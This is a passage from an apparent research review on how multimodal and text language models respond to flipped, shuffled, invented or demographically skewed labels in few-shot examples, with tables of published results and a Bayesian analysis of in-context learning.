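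In a related objection, Wang and colleagues argue that reversing "yes" and "no" is a low-effort shortcut that a model can pick up from the examples without relying on visual evidence. Their argument is most convincing when a question can be answered without the image. For example, if the label for "Is the grass green?" is "no", the text alone suggests that the labels are reversed.

The objection is weaker for questions whose answers vary from picture to picture. To get those consistently wrong, a model has to use the query's picture to determine which answer to reverse. Wang and colleagues did not test their objection on these prompts. How far the objection holds for them depends on how well the wording of AMBER's questions predicts their answers.

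They extend the objection to another experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which the examples had correct labels. The right response to all 500 queries was to admit that the question could not be answered from the picture, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would score 100%. In a further test, the models counted how often a letter occurred in a word shown as a picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models, with no examples and with eight random ones.

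| Model | Unanswerable, no examples | Unanswerable, eight examples | Letters, no examples | Letters, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 12.0 | 76.2 | 19.6 | 70.2 |
| IDEFICS2-8B | 0.6 | 37.4 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| IDEFICS-80B | 2.0 | 59.6 | 36.4 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | 33.4 | 77.4 | 91.4 |

The smallest model did best on the unanswerable questions. A tendency to answer "I don't know" explains this more easily than careful reading of the pictures does. However, the prompts included answerable examples, so they did not instruct the models to refuse every question.

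### Why GPT-4o kept to the facts

Xu and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o may have recognised the reversed rule but still answered factually because its safety training kept it from giving false answers. If so, its factual answers may not be a sign that it detected the false labels. They ran no experiment to test this explanation.

Their results with correct labels give some reason for doubt. Eight random examples raised GPT-4o's score on unanswerable questions by only 5.2 points, although admitting that a question has no answer is neither false nor unsafe. The six open models gained between 37 and 64 points. Examples seem to change GPT-4o's usual answers less than those of the open models, even when the change would be harmless and correct. They still have some effect on GPT-4o, which gained 14 points on counting letters.

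Instruction tuning is a more general explanation. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, studied Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of Google's text-only PaLM, in sizes from 8 to 540 billion weights. They counted the flipped answer as correct, the opposite of Xu and colleagues' convention, so a model that gives the true answer gets a low score. Flan-PaLM scored far below chance at every size. Before instruction tuning, PaLM could follow flipped labels to some extent.

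Wei and colleagues attribute the change to the prompts used in instruction tuning. The instruction and meaningful labels such as "positive" and "negative" both indicate the task, so a model can succeed in training without learning anything from the examples.

Their remedy, symbol tuning, removes both aids. They trained Flan-PaLM models further on 22 datasets with no instructions and with arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar" as labels, so the models could work out the task only from the examples. Accuracy on flipped labels then rose by 26.5 points for the smallest model and 34.0 for the largest, although the additional training contained no flipped labels. The average was still not significantly better than guessing, though the tuned models clearly followed the flipped labels on some datasets.

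Some evidence points to the same effect with pictures, though only from tests with correctly captioned examples. Dos Santos and colleagues compared Idefics2 before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version wrote much better captions without examples, but it scored lower than the base version when given examples, which they describe as a drop of 20 CIDEr-D points. The two versions share an architecture and a pretraining run. GPT-4o and the six open models differ in much more than instruction tuning, so Xu and colleagues' comparison cannot isolate its effect.

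Neutral labels, such as "A" for "no" and "B" for "yes", could help to decide between the two explanations. Neither label is a false statement, so safety training should not stop GPT-4o from learning them. If instruction tuning has made the model less responsive to examples in general, it should learn the labels slowly. Flan-PaLM shows the second pattern. The version with 62 billion weights scored 74.3% with clear instructions and meaningful labels, but 50.5% with neither, not far above the 42.4% expected from guessing.

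Neither explanation requires GPT-4o to compare a label with its picture. It could answer AMBER's questions from the query alone, so it would give the same answers whether it ignored the false labels or checked them.

### Newer models

The version of GPT-4o in these tests dates from May 2024. There appears to be no published flipped-label test with pictures on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is a control experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which the largest Qwen3-VL model did far worse with shuffled labels than with no examples at all. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a capable model simply answers from the query's picture.

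Recent text-only results are mixed. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) asked models to judge whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point. When "yes" and "no" were reversed, models that were only prompted did very badly, while models given additional training on the reversed task did much better. Yet in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, even models with just over a billion weights learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text. Resistance to wrong labels therefore varies with both the task and the model.

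The number of examples matters too. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model adopted reversed labels for the sentiment of financial news, but it needed substantially more examples to do so than to adopt a persona. Xu and colleagues used no more than eight examples, so their test doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have kept to the facts after fifty or a hundred flipped labels.

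## The view that larger models learn the wrong pairings they are shown

To learn from a correct example, a model has to connect the label to something in the image. A model that does this readily may also do it when the label is wrong. Some researchers therefore expect wrong labels to do the most harm to the models that learn best from correct ones, which are usually the larger models. If they are right, small models resist wrong labels only because they learn so little from any examples, and GPT-4o's resistance to flipped labels needs a separate explanation.

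### Flipped labels and model size in text

The early evidence comes from text-only models. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels in prompts for six tasks with two possible answers, such as judging sentiment or spotting hate speech. Each prompt held 16 examples per class, and answers were always scored against the true labels. The accuracy of small models changed little, and often stayed above 50% even when every label was reversed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. By the formula from the first section, it followed the reversed labels on about 84% of queries. Confusion can't explain such a low score, because guessing would give 50%.

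Jerry Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but their evidence is uneven. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, fell only to the level of guessing, so they counted it as a small model. They did not know the size of text-davinci-002. PaLM allows a cleaner comparison because its three sizes had the same training data and procedure. Accuracy in the PaLM models fell as low as 31%.

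When the labels were replaced with the neutral words "foo" and "bar", small models lost much of their accuracy and large ones lost little. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did no better than guessing at 8 and 62 billion parameters, but much better at 540 billion. So the ability to learn neutral labels and the tendency to follow reversed ones both grew with model size. They don't always increase together, though, since instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning "foo" and "bar" but less likely to follow reversed labels.

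In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) ran a similar test on eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that models of this size cannot flip their labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. No answer to a two-way question can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

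The plain accuracy figures are more informative. On SST-2, a set of positive and negative reviews, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 90.4% without examples, 92.5% with eight correct examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones. The drop shows that the model didn't ignore the flipped labels, but it could have been following them on about half of the reviews or guessing. A single flipped example lowered its accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks. Jerry Wei and colleagues used 32 examples rather than eight, so the model might have flipped more of its answers with a longer prompt.

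Flipped labels can even raise a model's score. When judging whether two questions meant the same thing, the same model scored 40.6% without examples and 71.6% with eight flipped ones. Following the labels every time would have given only 59.4%. The examples must therefore have taught the model something that didn't depend on which label went with which pair, perhaps the form of the answers or how common each one was. So a model's score without examples isn't always the score it would get by ignoring the labels.

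### Shuffled labels in Qwen3-VL

The closest equivalent with pictures is a control experiment by Wang and colleagues on Qwen3-VL, an open family of multimodal models with 2 to 235 billion weights. The experiment uses five simple tasks with computer-drawn shapes: counting circles, naming an object's colour, naming its shape, saying which way it faces, and saying where one shape lies relative to another.

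Wang and colleagues report that the drop in score from shuffled examples grew with model size. With 32 shuffled examples, the 2-billion-weight model scored 63.4%, almost the same as its 63.7% without examples, while the 235-billion-weight model fell from 81.1% to 57.5%. Guessing would give only about 16%, so a floor effect doesn't explain the small model's stability.

The large model's result doesn't fit a model that uses only the text or only the query's picture. A model that used only the text would score the same with correct and shuffled labels, but correct examples raised accuracy on these tasks and shuffled ones lowered it. A model that used only the query's picture, or one that checked the labels, would have stayed at about 81%, the large model's accuracy without examples. Given that accuracy, the large model could probably have checked most of the labels correctly.

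### How often the large model followed the labels

We can use the drop to roughly estimate how often the 235-billion-weight model follows the shuffled labels, assuming that on each query it either follows them or ignores them. If it follows them, for instance by copying the label of the example that looks most like the query, we assume it is right only by chance. Otherwise, we assume it scores 81.1%, as it does without examples.

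The simple counting task has eight possible answers and the other four tasks have six, so chance averages about 16%. If the model follows the labels on a share $f$ of queries, its accuracy is

$$a = (1-f)\times 81.1 + f \times 16.$$

Setting $a$ to 57.5 gives

$$f = \frac{81.1 - 57.5}{81.1 - 16} \approx 0.36,$$

so the model would be following the labels on about 36% of queries. The same calculation for the 2-billion-weight model gives less than 1%.

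Wang and colleagues did not test the assumed two-way split. The estimate also depends on the baseline for ignoring the labels. The 32-billion-weight model averaged about 91% on the simple tasks without examples and about 98% with 16 correct ones, so the 235-billion-weight model's baseline of 81.1% looks low. If shuffled examples still taught the larger model the form of the answers, and it could have scored 95% by ignoring the labels, the estimate would rise to about 47%. The estimate could also be too high. The scoring required an answer in curly brackets, and if the shuffled examples made the model produce unusable answers instead of wrong ones, they would have done so on about 29% of the queries it would otherwise have got right.

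### Confusion and lost trust

A model that follows shuffled labels and a model that guesses both score about 16%, so accuracy can't distinguish them. The drop might mean that contradictory examples confused the large model on a third of the queries. The text-only results rule out guessing because they come from flipped labels.

The length of the prompt is an unlikely cause, since correct examples made the prompt just as long and raised accuracy. The examples could also have distracted the model. In another control, Wang and colleagues gave the 32-billion-weight model correctly labelled examples about the colours of drawn shapes before asking it to count animals' legs. Its accuracy fell from 32.1% without examples to 20.2% with 16, which is no better than guessing among five answers. Correctly labelled examples can therefore greatly reduce accuracy if they come from a different task. But the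 shuffled examples in the main control had the same questions and possible answers as the query, and differed from helpful examples only in whether the labels matched the pictures. Even if the mismatch confused the model, the model must have related labels to pictures in some way for that to happen.

Swapping the labels consistently would show whether a model is guessing or following the labels. An experimenter could label every red object "green", every green one "brown", and so on in a cycle through the six colours. A model that guesses would still be right about 17% of the time, with its errors spread over the five wrong colours, while one that follows the labels would always give the swapped colour and never be right. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy for the shuffled prompts, without a breakdown of the wrong answers.

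Another possible explanation is that the large model detects that many labels are wrong and stops relying on the examples. Its accuracy should then return to 81.1%, the level without examples. It could fall below that level only if the wrong labels also made the model less certain about what the question meant, for example by leading it to consider a hidden meaning in "What colour is the circle?" A model that weighs competing interpretations like this has detected the mismatch, but its score looks the same as that of a model that has not.

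### Correct labels that contradict expectations

The same family of models gained a lot from correct examples. For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make realistic pictures that violate the models' priors, such as a three-legged peacock, a pink raven and a diamond-shaped stop sign. Other pictures showed normal animals and signs. Two people checked each picture without knowing the intended answer, and the final set had 650 normal pictures and 510 altered ones. The example labels were correct, and each answer appeared equally often where possible.

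With 16 examples, the 235-billion-parameter model gained 27.2 points on the altered pictures and 2.9 on the normal ones. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 15.1 points on the altered pictures and lost 1.6 on the normal ones. If the examples had taught only the form of the answers, scores should have risen on both kinds of picture. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the altered pictures. The larger models in this family therefore gained more from correct labels and lost more from shuffled ones, as this view predicts.

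Wang and colleagues also investigated what the examples change, using probes that translate each visual token into the words it most resembles. In the peacock picture, some tokens translate as "peacock", which suggests the usual answer of two legs, and others as "leg". They then prevented the model from attending to selected tokens in the query picture while it answered. Separately, they replaced the example pictures with blank ones and kept the labels. The table gives the 32-billion-weight model's accuracy in percent, on normal and altered pictures combined.

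| Condition | Counting legs | Naming colours | Naming shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 32.1 | 80.3 | 86.4 |
| No examples, tokens suggesting the usual answer hidden | 46.3 | 95.3 | 92.6 |
| No examples, equally many random tokens hidden | 28.2 | 83.8 | 79.2 |
| 16 correct examples | 54.4 | 92.2 | 94.5 |
| 16 correct examples, tokens showing the evidence hidden | 24.3 | 68.2 | 73.8 |
| 16 examples with blank pictures | 28.4 | 76.2 | 81.5 |

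Hiding the tokens that suggest the usual answer helped even without examples, so the model could already detect more than its answers showed. Examples had a similar effect, shifting the model's attention from those tokens to the ones that show the evidence. Hiding the evidence lowered its score by 20 to 30 points.

The last row is a mild case of wrong labels, because "3" doesn't fit a blank picture. Every other row in the table used correct labels. With the blank pictures, the model scored 4 to 5 points lower than it did without examples, whereas OpenFlamingo lost less than a point in question answering when white images replaced its example pictures. Nobody appears to have repeated the masking with shuffled labels, which could show whether such labels draw attention away from the evidence or leave it there and change the answer.

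Written reasoning made little difference. When Wang and colleagues turned on thinking mode, Qwen3-VL did about as well as without it, at both 4 and 32 billion weights. The small version of Google's Gemma-4 improved, but the 31-billion version did not improve consistently. These runs also used correct examples, so they don't show whether a model that reasons at length would notice shuffled labels.

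### The dispute over whether examples help

The gains on altered pictures contradict an earlier result. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial models on pictures such as a five-legged puma and an Adidas-like logo with four stripes. All five answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly, but they averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones, where about three quarters of their answers would have been right for the original. Adding a few correctly labelled examples of altered animals to the prompt did not help.

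Wang and colleagues attribute the result reported by Vo and colleagues to too few examples and too little variety in the answers. Their own results fit this explanation but come from different models, so they don't show that longer, more varied prompts would have helped the models Vo and colleagues tested. The two findings also differ less than the dispute suggests. Qwen3-VL with 32 billion weights correctly answered 4.2% of leg-counting questions about altered animals without examples and 35.8% with 16, so it still got nearly two thirds wrong. Gemma-4 with 31 billion weights did better, going from 21.3% to 70.1%.

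Vo and colleagues report that some of the models that reason before answering expressed doubts about the examples. Their appendix names OpenAI's o4-mini as a model that sometimes questioned the labels it was given, even though they were correct. The model seems to have compared the label "5 legs" with its prior knowledge of pumas instead of with the picture. A model that checks labels in this way would reject a true label on an unusual picture and accept a false one that matched its expectations. In a test that labels normal cats "dog", it would still seem to be checking labels against the image, because prior knowledge and the picture agree. A test that distinguishes the two kinds of checking needs unusual pictures, some labelled with what they show and others with what one would expect.

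### When correct examples lower accuracy

A fall in accuracy after shuffled examples is evidence about wrong labels only if correct examples don't cause a similar fall. Rostami tested 11 open models on a four-way version of CIFAR, with labels such as "cat" and "airplane", and found that even correct examples made most of them less accurate. Qwen2-VL-2B was right 94% of the time without examples, 43% after one correct example and 38% after 64.

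After seeing that single example, the model repeated that example's label in 83% of its answers. Shuffling the labels made hardly any difference, as we would expect if the model copies the latest label without comparing it with anything. Someone who ran only the shuffled condition would have seen accuracy fall sharply and might have concluded that the model had learned the false labels.

This doesn't undermine the result for the largest Qwen3-VL model, because correct examples improved its accuracy on the same tasks, but it shows why every model, including commercial ones, needs that comparison. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 88% without examples to 12% with four correct ones, then partly recovered. That figure comes from one run with at most 40 queries. Commercial models tend to answer at length, so Rostami gave them a stricter one-word instruction, but only when the labels were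 invented names. Some of the fall may therefore come from answers that the scoring failed to recognise.

Rostami also replaced the true names with invented ones, so that a model could score above 25% only by learning the pairings in the prompt. The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR pictures with no examples and with 8 or 16 examples, depending on the model.

| Model | Weights | True names | Invented names |
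|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 2 billion | 94% → 44% | 28% → 35% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 2 billion | 80% → 73% | 28% → 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7 billion | 96% → 79% | 32% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 billion | 96% → 96% | 24% → 61% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 7 billion | 100% → 71% | 40% → 21% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 11 billion | 84% → 24% | 28% → 16% |

Of the open models, only the two Qwen models with seven billion parameters learned the invented names. According to Rostami, they were also the only open models affected by whether the labels were correct, so the models that could learn from examples were again the ones sensitive to wrong examples. But LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which is the same size, did not learn the names, and neither did the larger Llama. Rostami concludes that training matters more than size. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also learned the invented names, even though its performance collapsed with the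 true ones.

A further experiment supports that conclusion. Rostami froze Qwen2-VL-2B and trained extra weights, about 1% of the total, on drawn shapes with invented names. After this training, the model's accuracy with 16 examples rose from 34% to 71% on invented names for the CIFAR pictures, although the training had included no CIFAR pictures. A model with two billion weights can learn pairings from a prompt if it is trained to. If learning pairings from a prompt also makes a model vulnerable to wrong ones, the retrained model should do worse with shuffled labels than with none, but Rostami did not test this.

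The association between model size and following wrong labels may therefore hold mainly within a model family. Larger Qwen3-VL models learn more from examples than smaller ones do, and they probably share most of their training. Across families, size is a poor predictor of whether a model will learn a wrong label.

### Misleading patterns in correct labels

A model can also learn a harmful pairing when every label is true. In *BiasICL* (2025), Xu, Janizek and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly diagnosed photos of skin lesions from patients with light or dark skin. They kept the number of examples fixed but varied how much the share of malignant lesions differed between the two groups. The models predicted malignancy more often for the group with the larger share of malignant examples, and the gap in their predictions reached 30 percentage points.

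Each example consisted of an image, a question, the possible answers and the correct one. The models apparently had to read skin tone from the images and connect it with the labels, although none of the questions were about skin tone. They couldn't have produced this pattern by counting labels, because the label counts within a single prompt are the same for every patient.

The effect was weaker, with a gap closer to 10 points, when the groups were men and women and the task was to find a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The models recognised skin tone accurately in photos but were much less accurate at telling a patient's sex from an X-ray, and Xu, Janizek and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference. They expect the problem to grow as models get better at recognising such groups, much as better learners in the other experiments were more sensitive to wrong labels.

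Unequal rates in the examples don't account for the whole gap in the skin task. Even when the examples had the same share of malignant lesions for both groups, GPT-4o predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often for dark skin after seeing them. Gemini already had a gap of about 20 points without any examples.

This study used the same May 2024 version of GPT-4o that kept to the facts when eight examples gave false answers about everyday objects. It could evidently pick up a pattern from example pictures. The results may differ because GPT-4o can tell from a photo whether it contains two cats, but judges skin lesions poorly and so relies more on the examples. If so, wrong labels would do the most damage on specialist tasks, where people are most likely to need examples and the model is least able to tell that a label is wrong.

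## Whether a wrong label is a false claim or a new rule for the task

Suppose a museum files its photographs of whales under "fish", following a very old cataloguing scheme. A curator puts eight of these photographs in a prompt, each labelled "fish", and asks a model to label a picture of a dolphin. The eight labels are false as statements about animals but correct under the museum's scheme, so "mammal" would be the wrong answer for this task.

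We can read a label as a claim about its picture, which can be true or false, or as an instruction about how to answer, which can be strange or unhelpful but not false. A model that follows a wrong label is making an error if the label is a claim, but is doing the task competently if the label is an instruction.

Researchers who work with text have run very similar experiments but treated wrong labels in some as errors and in others as a new rule for the task. Kang and Song (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, treat them as mistakes that inevitably occur when people label data, and propose a method to protect models from them. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, call it "harmful" when a model follows consistently wrong labels. They compare it to an inexperienced programmer who shows a coding model insecure code and gets more insecure code back,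 because the model has learned the programmer's mistakes along with what the programmer wants. Jerry Wei and colleagues, however, treat following reversed labels as an ability. So the score of 22.5% that text-davinci-002 got with reversed labels is either poor or impressive, depending on whether the labels were meant as a new rule.

The question in the prompt can help settle whether a wrong label is a false claim or a new rule. "Which animal is this?" calls for a fact, while "Which drawer does this photo go in?" calls for applying a rule. The flipped-label test by Xu and colleagues used factual questions, such as "Are there two cats in the image?", but the labels made sense only as a rule.

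### In-context learning as inference about the task

A model could also infer from the examples which reading is right. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that models learn to make such inferences in training. A biography continues as a biography from one sentence to the next, so a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading to predict the text well. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although "a physicist" would also be grammatical.

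On this account, the model's answer is an average over the tasks that could have produced the prompt. With a finite list of possible tasks, and the notation from the first section, the formula is

$$p(A \mid q, D) = \sum_{t} p(A \mid q, t)\; p(t \mid D), \qquad p(t \mid D) \propto p(t)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(A_i \mid x_i, t).$$

- $q$, $A$ and $D$ are the query, the answer and the examples, as before, and $n$ is the number of examples.
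- $t$ is a possible task, such as "name the animal truthfully" or "swap the names of cats and dogs".
- $p(A \mid q, t)$ is the probability of the answer if $t$ is the task.
- $p(t)$ is the prior probability of the task, before any examples.
- $x_i$ is the picture and question of example $i$, and $A_i$ is its label.
- $p(A_i \mid x_i, t)$ measures how well that label fits the task.
- $p(t \mid D)$ is the probability of the task given the examples. The sign $\propto$ means that these probabilities are scaled to add up to one.

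Xie and colleagues prove that all the weight shifts to the right task as the number of examples grows. Each example multiplies the weight of any other task, relative to the right one, by a factor typically below one, so that task's weight shrinks exponentially. The proof assumes that the right task appeared in training, that it differs enough from the others, and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. It also applies to artificial text, not images.

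Wang and colleagues apply the same formula to multimodal models. In their version, $t$ stands for a way of producing the answer, such as recalling how many legs a peacock has or counting the legs in the picture. Correctly labelled examples of unusual animals should shift weight from recalling to counting.

### How many swapped examples it takes

Suppose there are only two possible tasks. One is truthful labelling, with mistakes in 5% of the labels. The other swaps "cat" and "dog", with the same error rate and a prior probability of 0.001. A cat photo is labelled "dog" with probability 0.95 under the swapped rule and 0.05 under truthful labelling. Each swapped example therefore multiplies the odds of the swapped rule by 19, and each truthful one divides them by 19.

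The table gives the results for an ideal reader, meaning one who applies the formula exactly. The query shows a cat.

| Swapped examples, with no truthful ones | Probability of the swapped rule | Probability of the answer "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 7% |
| 2 | 27% | 29% |
| 3 | 87% | 84% |
| 4 | 99% | 94% |

If one label among eight is wrong, the other seven reduce the probability of the swapped rule to about 2 in 100 billion. An ideal reader would therefore discount a single wrong label, but would adopt the swapped rule if the labels were consistently swapped.

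In both cases, the ideal reader has to compare every label with its picture, because the formula depends on how well each label fits. So a model that follows eight flipped labels may have checked all eight. A model that only copies labels would give the same answers, but its errors would increase steadily with each wrong label, while an ideal reader's errors would jump between the second and third wrong labels.

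By the same arithmetic, the eight flipped labels in the test by Xu and colleagues multiply the odds of the flipped rule by about 17 billion, yet GPT-4o still answered according to the facts. Perhaps it gives such a rule almost no prior probability, or gives human labels an error rate far above 5%. The formula also predicts the next label in the prompt, mistakes included, rather than the true answer, so safety training or instruction tuning could explain the result too.

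### What an ideal reader does with shuffled labels

Shuffled labels fit neither of the two tasks, so we add a third, in which someone labels each picture by tossing a coin. Suppose this task also has a prior probability of 0.001. The probability that the labels are random rises to 43% if four of eight labels fit their pictures, and to 99.8% if eight of sixteen do.

An ideal reader who is almost sure that the labels are random gives "cat" and "dog" nearly equal probabilities, but the true answer gets slightly more because there is still a small chance that the labels are truthful. A model with these probabilities would be right every time if it always gave its most probable answer, but only about half the time if it drew its answer at random according to them.

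This matters for the drop in accuracy that shuffled labels caused in the largest Qwen3-VL model. Wang and colleagues scored a single sampled answer for each query and set of examples, so some of the drop could come from the model recognising that the labels were random and imitating them. Repeating the test with the model's most probable answer would show how much. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) suggests that capable models might imitate random answers in this way.

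Their own experiments used text-only models from the LLaMA and Falcon families and measured probabilities as well as accuracy. Random labels made the models less certain and lowered the probability of the correct label, sometimes when accuracy had hardly changed. The largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, got worse on all nine tasks by this measure. So shuffled labels may affect a model even when its accuracy holds up.

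Some effects of wrong labels are not what we would expect from an ideal reader. Halawi and colleagues gave the text-only model GPT-J 40 examples. Compared with all-correct labels, its accuracy was 28 points lower when every label followed a consistent wrong rule, 15 points lower with random labels, and 12 points lower when half of the labels were correct and half followed the wrong rule. In that last case, the evidence for the two rules cancels out, and an ideal reader would still consider the true answer most probable. Some of the 12-point gap may be the lost benefit of correct examples, but some is probably harm from the wrong labels. With the consistent wrong rule, GPT-J also chose the rule's answer about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start, so it was learning the rule and not just getting confused.

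### Telling the model what the labels are for

A user can change the inference by adding an instruction. The sentence "some labels may be wrong" in effect raises the expected error rate. If that rate goes from 5% to 30% for both rules in the example above, each swapped label multiplies the odds by only 2.3, and the swapped rule needs nine swapped examples instead of three to become more likely than not. The sentence "these labels follow our own scheme" raises the prior probability of the swapped rule. If that probability goes from 0.001 to 0.5, with the error rate still at 5%, a single swapped example brings it to 95%.

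Kossen and colleagues tried three instructions of the second kind with flipped labels. One told the model that "negative" meant "positive" and vice versa, another told it to flip the meaning of all answers, and the third told it to ignore its prior knowledge. The instructions, especially the first two, helped with few examples, but with many examples none was better than no instruction. The formula predicts roughly this, because enough examples outweigh any prior. However, performance sometimes dipped between these extremes, which Kossen and colleagues think could mean that the model had forgotten the instruction. The instructions also had surprisingly little effect on LLaMA-2-70B.

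Instructions also offer a fairer way to judge a model. An experimenter could show it the same eight mislabelled pictures twice, explaining first that a careless assistant wrote the labels and then that the labels follow a private code. A competent model should name the real animal in the first case and apply the code in the second. A model that gives the same answer both times has failed one of the two tests, whichever reading of the labels we prefer.

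### Labels with no meaning of their own

Arbitrary labels remove the ambiguity. A made-up word like "dax" has no existing meaning for the picture to contradict, so following the label is clearly right. An ideal reader would also learn such names quickly. If "dax" is equally likely to mean either of two kinds of object, and 5% of labels are wrong, a single example raises the probability of the kind it shows to 95%.

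In the dax-and-perpo task of *VL-ICL Bench*, every model scored 0% without examples. The table gives the best score each model reached with any number of examples.

| Model | Best score with invented names |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 98.7% |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5 | 91.0% |
| Mantis | 84.3% |
| GPT-4V | 78.0% |
| IDEFICS-80B | 62.5% |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | 58.2% |
| Otter | 28.5% |

A model that picked one of the two names in the prompt at random would score about 50%, so the scores of IDEFICS and OpenFlamingo are weaker than they look. With the objects' real names, IDEFICS reached 94.7% and GPT-4V 90.0%. The difference shows how much these models relied on already knowing the names.

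Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) set a harder version of the task in *Decompose, Compare, and Decide*. The prompt showed one picture from each of five classes, and the model had to say which class a sixth picture belonged to, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They used twelve image collections, from dog breeds and aircraft to yoga poses and Egyptian hieroglyphs, and labelled the examples either with real class names or with "Class 1" to "Class 5".

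They also split the task into pairs, showing the model the query picture with one example at a time and asking whether both belonged to the same class. The example for which "Yes" scored highest determined the answer.

| Model | Real names, one prompt | "Class 1" to "Class 5", one prompt | No names, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 60.8% | 23.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.3% | 51.4% | 83.4% |
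| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.9% | 27.8% | 78.9% |

InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL could compare the pictures well enough, but they did barely better than guessing with neutral labels in an ordinary few-shot prompt. Further training on 1,000 five-way prompts with real names raised Qwen3-VL's score with neutral labels to 55.5%, still far below its score with pairs.

A model may resist wrong labels only because it learns little from any examples. A test of wrong labels should therefore include a version that uses arbitrary names as labels, to show whether the model can follow the examples' labels at all.

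Success at following labels can also be misleading about what a model has learned. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that learns to label pictures of lions "dog" may only be replacing one word with another. It has adopted a rule but may not have learned anything new about what lions look like.

### Examples that fit more than one rule

Three cats labelled "dog" fit both the rule that swaps the two names and the rule "always answer 'dog'". If the next picture shows a dog, the swap rule gives "cat" and the other gives "dog". In such cases the model's answer depends on which rule has the higher prior probability, $p(t)$ in the formula.

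Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, measured such preferences in Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. They photographed simple toy objects that could not have appeared in any model's training data. In one task, a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere was a "fep", and the model had to name a yellow cube. The answer "dax" matches by shape, and "fep" by colour. In another, three objects of the same shape and colour shared a name, and the model had to judge whether the name also applied to an object that matched only in shape or only in colour. In a third, the model had to pick the odd one out from a group of objects.

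Overall, the models preferred shape. In the two naming tasks, this preference was stronger when the examples were pictures than when they were descriptions such as "a green cube". In the odd-one-out task, Claude showed the opposite pattern. The models gave more weight to whichever feature a description mentioned first. Allen and colleagues suggest that this may be because writers tend to mention what matters, whereas a photograph shows every feature, relevant or not.

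None of these labels was wrong, but the results show that whether a label is wrong can depend on the rule. If a further example called a yellow cube a "fep", a model that classified by shape would have to treat the label as a mistake, but one that classified by colour would not. A model that has settled on a different rule from the user's may therefore discount a label the user meant seriously. This may be more likely with pictures than with a text version of the same prompt.

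### Where models depart from ideal inference

Kossen and colleagues tested whether models do three things we would expect of an ideal learner: use the labels, overcome their priors when given enough examples, and give every example equal weight. The models did only the first. They reacted to random labels, and they learned to tell which of two members of the team had written a private message, a task that cannot have been in their training data.

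On the second test, the models learned flipped labels to some extent, but they remained less certain than with correct labels, and adding examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. As the formula predicts, the models learned correct labels fastest, then "A" and "B", then flipped labels. Swapping which letter stood for "positive" made no difference. The lasting gap is harder to explain, because the prior would eventually stop mattering for an ideal reader with equal error rates.

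For the third test, Kossen and colleagues used prompts with equal numbers of correct and flipped labels. Some prompts began with the correct labels, some began with the flipped ones, and others alternated. The models favoured whichever rule they had seen most recently, although order should make no difference under the formula, which multiplies the evidence from all examples. A run of wrong labels just before the query is therefore likely to do more harm than the same labels at the start.

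The models' behaviour can be defended. A reader who thinks the rule may change partway through a prompt has good reason to trust recent examples more, and one who expects people to apply a flipped rule carelessly has good reason to be less certain of it. With suitable priors, the formula can fit a wide range of behaviour.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that doesn't depend on the choice of priors, as long as the order of the data carries no information. A model can predict the next item directly, or first make up several items and then predict. The made-up items contain no new information, so a Bayesian model's two predictions should agree on average. In experiments with artificial data on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the predictions agreed over short made-up sequences but diverged over longer ones. The models'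 uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data in the way Bayesian theory requires.

Extra correctly labelled images can make a model less accurate, although an ideal reader would gain from them. When Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B five correctly labelled examples of each class instead of one, its average accuracy on yoga poses, Lego bricks and industrial parts fell from 73.9% to 50.2%.

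## Which source prevails when text and a single picture disagree

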